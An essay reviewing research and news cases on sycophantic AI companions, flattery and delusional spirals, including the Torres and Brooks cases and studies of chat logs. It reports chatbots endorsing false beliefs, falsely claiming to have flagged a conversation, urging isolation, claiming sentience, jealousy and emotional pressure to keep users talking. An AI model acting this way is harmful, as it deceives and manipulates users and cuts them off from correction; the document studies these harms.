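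Suppose a friend agrees with Maya 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. Each yes doubles the odds that she is right (0.80 / 0.40 = 2). Suppose her companion agrees 98% of the time when she is right and 93% of the time when she is wrong. Its yes multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. Maya would need about thirteen independent yeses from the companion to get as much evidence as one yes from the friend gives her.

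If she starts at even odds and hears ten independent yeses from the companion, the odds rise to about 1.7 to 1, and she should be about 63% confident. If she treats the companion's yeses like the friend's, she doubles the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and ends up 99.9% confident. Her only mistake is underestimating how readily the companion agrees. If the last nine yeses repeat the first, she should be only 51% confident.

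An objection from such a companion is slightly stronger evidence that Maya is wrong than an objection from the friend. The companion's objection divides the odds that she is right by 3.5 (0.07 / 0.02), while the friend's divides them by 3 (0.60 / 0.20). But when she is wrong, the companion objects only 7% of the time, compared with 60% for the friend.

A more candid companion's agreement would be better evidence, but the companion would still rely on Maya's account. Suppose it judges perfectly whatever it reads. When Maya is right, her account supports her. When she is wrong, she leaves out the decisive fact 70% of the time. The companion will then agree with her every time she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. If she starts out thinking she is as likely to be right as wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to 59%. Asking again about the same account, or asking a second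 perfect judge, would add nothing. To do better, the companion would have to get her to supply what she left out.

### How readily chatbots agree

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models endorsed these actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged against every one of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

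In one case reported by The Decoder, a Reddit user had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The 51% endorsement rate exaggerates the gap between the models and a single friend. Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which the forum had judged against the writer, which set the human rate at zero, but any one friend would sometimes have sided with the writer. The models also withheld their endorsement about half the time. If a model agreed with 98% of writers who were right and 51% of those who were wrong, its agreement would nearly double the odds that a writer was right, much like the friend's. The companion in the worked example is far more agreeable than that. However, someone who asks strangers for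 a verdict may give a fuller account than someone who wants comfort.

Companions may also be more agreeable than other chatbots because developers make them warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth has this effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the content, and trained five models on the results. Then they asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

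The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agreement. People often turn to a companion when they are sad, which may be when its answers are least accurate.

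Retraining alone did not cause the errors. Three models trained on colder rewrites of the same replies were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

The main tests used questions with clear answers, unlike most of what people ask a companion, but the researchers also found early signs of the same pattern in personal advice. When they asked for warmth in a model's written instructions instead of training the model to be warm, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. How much accuracy a model loses therefore seems to depend on how developers make it warm.

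### What agreement does to judgment

In the most realistic of their three experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who got the disapproving one. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after endorsing ones.

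The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference must be due to the disapproval. It is therefore also evidence that a chatbot can make people reconsider. It is less clear whether the chatbot corrected them, because Cheng and colleagues had asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, and some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

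The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain their effect. A question about how Ines might describe the evening could have led Maya to go back to the messages.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political views. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on subjects such as gun control. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Participants also came to think of themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

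*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a different result. It used chatbots to try to strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations reduced people's confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that any of them increased it. Perhaps arguing for a view strengthens it less than simply approving of it. The three-week advice trial casts doubt on that explanation, because people with a sycophantic AI became no more certain than those with a neutral one. It is well established that one affirming conversation can make people surer of themselves than a challenging one does, but much less clear that the effect builds up over repeated conversations.

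A chatbot can also mislead people without praising them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot then gave them another example. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. The example 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong.

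| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, with instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People did no better with the ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1, than with the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses, and the two raised their confidence by about the same amount. People did best with examples chosen at random, regardless of their guesses, even compared with examples chosen to contradict them. This suggests an adviser's independence can matter more than its willingness to disagree. But the task took about five minutes, and more people dropped out of the random group than the others, which makes the exact gap uncertain.

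Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule. A person holds each possible rule *h* with some probability *p*(*h*) and states a guess drawn from those probabilities. The chatbot then picks an example *d* that would be typical if the guess were true. Across all the guesses people might make, the examples turn up exactly as often as their beliefs already predicted, so on average the examples teach them nothing:

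average of *p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*h*)

Each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and grows more confident in it. A group of such people would become more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

### Whether users notice

Maya could in principle detect an over-agreeable companion by counting how many times in a row it agrees with her. The friend in the worked example would agree ten times in a row only 11% of the time, even if she were always right. The companion would do so 82% of the time if she were always right and 48% of the time if she were always wrong. A long run of agreement is therefore a sign that an adviser agrees with nearly everything.

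People often seem not to recognize flattery from a chatbot. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". They trusted it more than the disapproving one and were more inclined to use it again. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement influenced them just as much, so distrusting AI did not protect them from its flattery. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that Rathje and colleagues also concluded that people have a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI".

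The long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed recognised the risks, and some had developed habits to guard against them. One regularly reminded himself that he was talking to a language model. But these users kept using their companions, and stigma made it hard to discuss the companions with other people. One participant deleted a screenshot of a conversation within two hours of posting it because of harassment, and reported receiving death threats. Users who begin to doubt a companion may therefore have few people they can comfortably ask about it.

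A missing fact is much harder to notice than constant agreement. Owen could work out that his companion agrees with everything, but he could reread every conversation without learning what his manager does in January. The premise that users cannot easily notice the loss of outside correction is therefore strong when neither the user nor the companion has the relevant facts, but weak when the problem is flattery.

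### A model of growing false confidence

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to ask whether careful reasoning could protect a user. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user holds it with great confidence. The user in the model reasons perfectly and has no wish to be flattered. She starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, for example that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

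1. The user states one of the two claims, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
3. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports what she has just said. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
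4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply that favours the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each reply that favours the true claim divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard twelve more replies for it than against it. Kartik Chandra and his colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often she reached that level of certainty within 100 rounds.

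With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became nearly certain of a false claim. The rate was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic (π = 1), half of all users became nearly certain of the false claim, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion they stated first.

#### A chatbot that tells only the truth

In that version, the chatbot can invent facts. The researchers also tested one that can only choose between the two true facts it has drawn. The model's settings determine how often each kind of chatbot supports the false claim:

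| | After the user states the false claim | After the user states the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial reply | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic reply, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Sycophantic reply, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the two facts favours the false claim (1 − 0.6²). Truthfulness helps because sometimes neither fact does, which leaves the chatbot with nothing to support the claim. But most of a truthful chatbot's replies can still favour the false claim even when most of the evidence is against it.

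Once a user states the false claim every time, most of what she hears from a chatbot that can invent facts will support that claim if π exceeds about 17%. If the chatbot must tell the truth, the threshold is about 42%. The researchers cite an estimate of π for leading models of 50% to 70%, which is above both thresholds. In the simulations, truthfulness made false certainty less common, but false certainty still became more common as π rose.

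#### A user who has been warned

The researchers then gave the user an accurate understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot works. She does not know how often it flatters her (π), so she estimates this from its replies while she weighs the claim. If the chatbot nearly always takes her side, she soon discounts it and stays undecided. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At those rates many replies are honest, so she is right to give them some weight, but she cannot always tell honest agreement from flattery.

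Once π reached 0.2, warned users were still more likely to become falsely certain with a truthful chatbot than with an impartial one. The truthful chatbot also did them more harm than the one that invents facts. Chandra's team suggests this is because selective truth leaves fewer signs of sycophancy for them to detect.

However, the remaining risk in the model is small. A perfect reasoner who starts at even odds and correctly understands the range of chatbots she might meet will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over that range. This follows from Bayes' rule. The researchers reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real users also reason less well, so the model is better evidence that warnings leave some risk than of how large that risk is.

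Most experiments on real warnings have tested chatbots that argue with people, not ones that flatter them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) both report that people are harder to persuade when they have been warned beforehand. This resistance is useful against propaganda, but a user who became warier of everything her companion told her might also dismiss its corrections.

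#### Adding a third party

The model contains only a user and a chatbot, with no one like Tom or Rob, so it represents a user who has already lost every outside reference point on the question.

Suppose the user who always states the false claim has a friend who occasionally tells her an impartial fact as strong as the chatbot's. If the chatbot is truthful and π is 0.5, 52% of its replies support the false claim, and one fact from the friend for every five replies is enough to cancel their net effect on her belief. At π = 0.7, she needs about two facts for every three replies. If the chatbot can invent facts and π is 0.5, she needs two for every reply, more than a friend could supply over a long evening's conversation.

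Facts from real friends can be much stronger than the weak ones in the model. A single reminder of Ines's two requests might outweigh dozens of sympathetic replies, if Maya hears and believes it.

### Evidence that chatbots can change minds

The clearest evidence on whether a companion can correct anyone comes from experiments with conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot had substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people to find out why it worked.

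Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a chatbot then argued against their reasons. In the second of the two new experiments, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who had discussed something unrelated. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory leaned against it afterwards. The chatbot also persuaded people whose friends and family shared the belief and so would not have corrected them.

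The researchers removed possible causes one at a time. The effect did not detectably weaken when they told people that the chatbot would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate or halved the length of the replies. A single tailored message worked nearly as well as a conversation. The effect became much smaller only when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Belief then fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual version in the same experiment.

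This success therefore does not carry over easily to a user's private life. A chatbot has plenty of information about the moon landing but none about the messages from Ines. It can reason about Maya's account and suggest other explanations, but it lacks the kind of counterevidence that produced most of the effect in these experiments.

Other research confirms that chatbots can change minds. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, largely because it could supply more information more quickly. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a model that had no instructions to persuade still shifted people's opinions, with larger shifts among those who had disagreed with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42%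 of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

People may also resist a chatbot less than they would a friend. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. Owen might therefore accept a claim from a companion that he would dispute if Rob made it.

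A user might accept a companion's mistake as readily as its correction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 people were unsure about. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had informed them. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced the harm, much as truthfulness does in Chandra's model. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. A later correction could also undo the damage, but someone who consults only the companion might never receive one.

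#### Eight weeks of quiet disagreement

People in most of these experiments had agreed to discuss a set subject, whereas companion users choose what to talk about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

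Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation (0.36). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Karthik Tadepalli similarly argues in the essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is no evidence in everyday life of the persuasive power AI shows in studies.

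This is good evidence that a chatbot cannot easily reshape its users' politics over a couple of months. It is weaker evidence about a companion that agrees with its user, because the covert chatbot was pushing against people's views, on a subject they may rarely have raised and could read about elsewhere. Maya brings up her friends most evenings, the companion takes her side, and she can't read about the dinner anywhere else.

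The result also suggests that a companion is unlikely to correct people through occasional gentle hints. The open conversation worked far better, so a companion that lacks evidence or never states its disagreement plainly will probably change few minds.

### Which companions correct

On almost every subject, a companion fails to replace correction from other people if its developer trained it to be warm without protecting its accuracy, or if it chooses facts and examples to suit what the user has just said. Accuracy is not enough, because a companion can support a false belief by selecting true facts. Making it disagree with the user is not enough either. In the rule-discovery task, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses helped less than examples chosen without regard to them, and in the conspiracy experiments, disagreement without evidence had little effect.

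A good companion can correct its user better than most friends can on public matters, such as whether a drug is safe or a rumour is true. To do this, it must look for evidence before it considers what the user hopes to hear, and disagree openly when the evidence contradicts the user's belief. It may be the best source of correction available to a user whose friends all share the same false belief.

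On private matters, the most useful companion would ask what the other person might say, ask to see the actual messages, and say how much its answer depends on the user's side of the story. It might have led Maya to notice the two requests in her messages. It could have asked Owen whether his colleagues had lost shifts too, but he would have had to ask someone at work to find out.

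## What severe cases show about losing outside correction

Owen misjudged a manager who had cut his shifts, but in the worst documented cases, people who talked to a chatbot for weeks came to believe that the world was a simulation or that they had found a formula that could take down the internet. News reports and chat logs from these cases help explain why nobody corrected these people sooner.

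### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, started using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that people live in a computer-generated world, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of Kashmir Hill's New York Times report. Longreads (2025) quotes one of ChatGPT's replies: "This world wasn't built for you. It was built to contain you." Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT advised him to have minimal interaction with other people, and that he cut ties with friends and family.

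Torres eventually suspected that ChatGPT was lying and confronted it. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* describes this confrontation as the culmination of his spiral. According to the New York Times, the chatbot then confessed to manipulating him, and he believed the confession. When the Times article appeared, he was still talking to ChatGPT and thought it was sentient, having replaced one false belief with another from the same source.

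Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter and single father of three who lives outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start of his story to 6 May 2025. It began with an innocent question about mathematics. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that he spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam.

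Brooks had doubts while this was happening. The New York Times reported that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him each time. Because every answer came from the same chatbot, the later reassurances added little evidence to the first.

Brooks also consulted other people, which the argument about companions assumes users stop doing. He texted friends, who were excited but did not know enough to check the mathematics. He emailed security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. When they didn't answer, ChatGPT told him that his findings were too serious for them to respond, and that a security agency was probably watching him. Agencies would probably ignore an email like his whether or not the formula worked, so their silence was hardly evidence, but ChatGPT's explanation allowed Brooks to take it as support.

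Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole chat log. Nolan (2025), in *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, reports that Adler found ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks, falsely, that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Someone who believes the company's staff are reading along may take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

So Brooks had company and consulted people, but they did not correct him. His friends were only a weak outside check, because they had heard his account and could not test it.

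#### How Brooks got out

Brooks finally described his discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero, and he stopped believing in it. Nolan also credits Gemini, but cites the New York Times, so this is not a second source. There is no obvious reason to doubt the account, since Brooks gave it himself and it doesn't make him look particularly good.

An outside reference point therefore need not be human. Brooks's belief concerned mathematics and physics, and Gemini had information on these subjects that came from neither him nor ChatGPT. His friends were also independent of ChatGPT, but they could tell him less about these subjects.

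It also mattered that Gemini had not taken part in the previous three weeks of conversation. When Brooks gave it a fresh description, it had no earlier replies to stay consistent with. Torres, by contrast, took his doubts to the chatbot that had created the problem.

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat logs from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports such users. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

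The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user describing isolation. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score every message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each kind, with the three messages before it as context. For most kinds, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

To check the model, three people judged each of 560 sampled messages. The model's labels matched the majority judgment 77.9% of the time. Most of its errors were false alarms, and the majority confirmed only 183 of its 299 flags. Many of the totals are therefore probably too high.

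Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, although one chart caption gives the figure as more than 70%. Either figure sounds worse than it is, because their definition of sycophancy was broad. It covered emotional reassurance and restating what the user had said to show understanding, as a good listener would. Neither figure can be compared with the 9% of guidance conversations in which Anthropic's classifier found Claude sycophantic.

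Messages that attribute grand significance to the user or the user's ideas are a narrower category that fits the reported cases better. They made up 37.5% of the chatbots' messages. One chatbot told a user that a shift the user had just described was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". But in the human check, a majority of reviewers confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages the model had flagged for this, so the true rate may be far lower.

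#### Affection and longer conversations

After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues estimated this with a regression for each kind of message:

log(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the message is of this kind, otherwise 0) + *c* × (share of the conversation completed)

The ratio of the two lengths is *e* to the power of *b*. When the chatbot implied in a message that it was sentient, the conversation lasted more than 50% longer.

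The regression can't show whether affection keeps people talking, because it would give the same result if romantic conversations were long for other reasons. Suppose a user exchanges 400 messages with a companion in a romantic conversation on Sunday and ten about a recipe on Monday. Halfway through each conversation, 200 messages remain on Sunday and five on Monday, even if no declaration of love prolonged the Sunday conversation.

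After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

#### Family and friends in the logs

The logs are less useful on isolation than their size suggests, because none of the 28 kinds of message is about the user's family or friends. The closest kind is a chatbot's claim to have a special connection with the user that others lack, for example that it will keep telling the user the truth "even if no one else listens". Such claims appeared at least five times in the logs of 17 of the 19 users, and made up about 8% of chatbot messages in an average log. Sixteen users also said at least five times that they felt alone, misunderstood or cut off.

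In one log, a user who had come to believe that AI was sentient brought the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". The user had been open enough to raise outside information, but the chatbot gave them a reason to distrust it, which began to turn their bubble into an echo chamber.

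It is unclear how often this happened in the other logs. By Moore and colleagues' count, chatbots explained away contrary evidence in 2.7% of their messages, but the human check contained no confirmed examples, so nobody knows how reliable that count is.

Like the surveys of companion users, the logs can't establish whether isolation came first. Brooks's history is ambiguous too. Futurism reports that he had gone through a divorce and liquidated his recruiting business, which might have left him with fewer people to rely on. The logs of 11 of the 19 users are dated and span between about one year and nearly three. Researchers could use these logs to check whether complaints of loneliness became more common before or after the first delusional messages, but the published figures are totals for each user's whole log.

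The selection of cases also limits the findings. The researchers sought out people who had come to harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. The collection is therefore useful for studying how a spiral can work, but it contains no heavy users who stayed well, and they may have received just as much flattery and affection.

The two reported cases also developed too quickly to fit the original worry about a slow loss over months well. Torres and Brooks had both used ChatGPT for practical tasks for a long time without apparent trouble, and then lost touch with reality within weeks.

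### Replaying the conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, tested whether other models would have done better. They took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of these users. They gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another model to judge it. They then discarded that reply and repeated the process at the user's next message, keeping the original chatbot's replies in the conversation.

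The table shows the share of replies with delusional content, which includes endorsing a false belief, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the model lacks, and talking about mystical awakenings.

| Model | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
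| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did much better on a second attempt. The researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model would tend to look better on a new attempt. The fair baseline for GPT-5.4 is therefore GPT-4o's second result, 50.3%, and the improvement over it is still large.

Newer models were not always better, however. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed affection or a special bond in 13.6% of its replies, and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 27.0%.

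A Gemini model talked Brooks out of his belief when he described it afresh, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given other users' conversations to continue, went along with the users most of the time. Another company's chatbot is therefore not automatically an independent adviser. If a user pastes in a long conversation full of praise and asks the second chatbot to carry on, it may respond as the first one did.

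Longer conversation histories made some of the model's behaviour worse. Moore and colleagues added up to 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the usual excerpt. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages also raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of affection or a special bond by about 6. The researchers controlled for how much of the same behaviour the earlier replies already contained, so the model was not merely copying them.

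This is especially a problem for companions, because a long shared history is much of their appeal. It also suggests an easy precaution. A user who wants a second opinion could open a new conversation with memory switched off and describe the matter neutrally, perhaps as somebody else's. The earlier conversation would then have no influence on the answer, though any gaps in the user's account would remain.

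The replay method probably makes good models look worse than they would be in practice. It always places a model in a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, even if the model would have challenged Brooks on the first day. But most of the tests used 20 messages or fewer, while Brooks's conversation ran to about a million words, so the tests may also miss how a good model would behave after three weeks.

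### How often ordinary conversations go this way

Logs from people who came to harm can't provide a rate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, started from ordinary use instead, with 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Automated classifiers looked for three kinds of distortion. Maya's case could involve all of them:

- Reality distortion is a false belief about the world, such as that Ines stayed away out of spite.
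- Value judgment distortion occurs when a user hands over a moral judgment, as Maya would if she asked whether Ines was a bad person and adopted the answer.
- Action distortion occurs when a user hands over a personal decision or the words for it, for example by sending Ines a message that the chatbot wrote and that Maya would not have written.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, since a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values or later does. Severe potential was rare. Reality distortion, the most common of the three types, reached that level in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

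Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and could not follow anyone over time, so the share of users affected by severe reality distortion is unknown. If it occurred at random, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one conversation with severe distortion (1 − 0.99924³⁰⁰). But it is probably concentrated in far fewer people, who each have many such conversations.

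They also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as users acting on a false belief, and found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. These users had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Users who had sent messages drafted by the AI regretted it more often, and some wrote things like "it wasn't me". This fits the premise that users do not easily notice the loss of correction, at least for beliefs. Users can learn from the recipient's reply that a message went badly, but they may never get a reply that challenges a false belief about someone's motives.

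Potential reality distortion most often concerned what was going on in other people's minds. In some conversations, Claude declared that a person it knew only from the user's description was clearly a narcissist. In others, it called partners "toxic" or "abusive" and told users to block them or leave. Some users ended relationships based on these judgments.

Such a verdict can mislead a user and also lead them to dismiss someone who could correct them. If Maya accepts that Ines is manipulative, she will discount anything Ines tells her about the dinner. But some partners are abusive, and the classifiers, like Claude, had only the user's side of the story. A user whom Claude encouraged to leave a violent man would not have lost a reliable source of correction.

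In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those that the classifiers flagged as having moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. People who rate chatbot conversations may not be typical, but their ratings are consistent with experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants trusted an endorsing chatbot more than a disapproving one.

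#### Users who turned away from help

Sharma and colleagues separately looked for reliance, meaning difficulty functioning without the AI. A summary of the severe cases describes people who consulted Claude before nearly every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Some mentioned no other support, and others dismissed the support they had, saying for instance that their family "wouldn't be helpful".

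Some of these users avoided other people even though Claude recommended seeking support elsewhere. In those conversations, Claude did not cause the isolation by speaking against anyone, and its advice alone was not enough to reverse it. The researchers estimated that most users with moderate or severe reliance still had at least partial support from other people.

All of this evidence comes from summaries that a language model wrote about groups of conversations, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations to protect users' privacy. The summaries can show that a pattern exists, but outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether a family would have helped.

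A small study of dedicated companion apps, which might be worse than Claude, found few users who said they had no need to talk to other people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 chat histories, excluding role-play, donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. In 72 histories, users showed at least one sign of relying heavily on the companion, although the signs included merely confiding in it or treating it as a real companion. In 13, users let the companion decide emotional questions, such as whether they were overthinking a worry about their relationship. Only five users said in their chats that they had no need to talk to others, and the researchers identified one case in which the companion had displaced a human relationship.

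These low numbers are only partly reassuring. For half of the users with dated histories, the history covered no more than a few hours, so many of the conversations were too short to show a gradual withdrawal. People also have little reason to tell a companion that they have stopped calling their friends.

### Companions that speak against other people

Besides taking the place of other people, a companion could give the user reasons to avoid or distrust them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25, and 13 also shared excerpts from their chats.

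When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her AI companion told her that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand her. The remark was mild, and a kind friend might have said the same. But she also said that she trusted the companion more and asked for its judgment more often after it praised her habit of giving up when things got hard. Hers is one of the few accounts in which a companion's validation leads directly to the user giving it more authority, though it is one person's recollection.

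Another woman had a boyfriend as well as a companion. When she mentioned him, the companion asked why she had another man, so she began to call him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, it sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and claiming it could be better. A third woman's companion told her to change her dress before a party because she would attract attention, and it threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had based this companion on a character in a novel who had a mental illness, which may explain some of its behaviour.

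Others had a better experience. When one user said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should and added, "But until then, you always have me." A companion can encourage other relationships while still presenting itself as the one to fall back on.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users. But their evidence comes from what the companions wrote, and a model trained on romantic fiction might produce jealous lovers without anyone planning it. They do have some evidence of a financial motive. One participant quickly used up her free messages whenever she and her companion argued, and then had to pay for more to make peace.

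Pressure to stay in a conversation is better documented than hostility to other people. In the audit of goodbyes mentioned earlier, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, more than a third of the companions' replies used emotional pressure, such as hinting that the user was about to miss something. In follow-up experiments, such replies kept people chatting longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A plea to stay ten more minutes may make a user late for dinner with a friend, but it doesn't give the user a reason to distrust that friend.

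#### Allegations in court

Some families have made more serious claims in court. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother alleges that he had become strongly attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrawn from life offline. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

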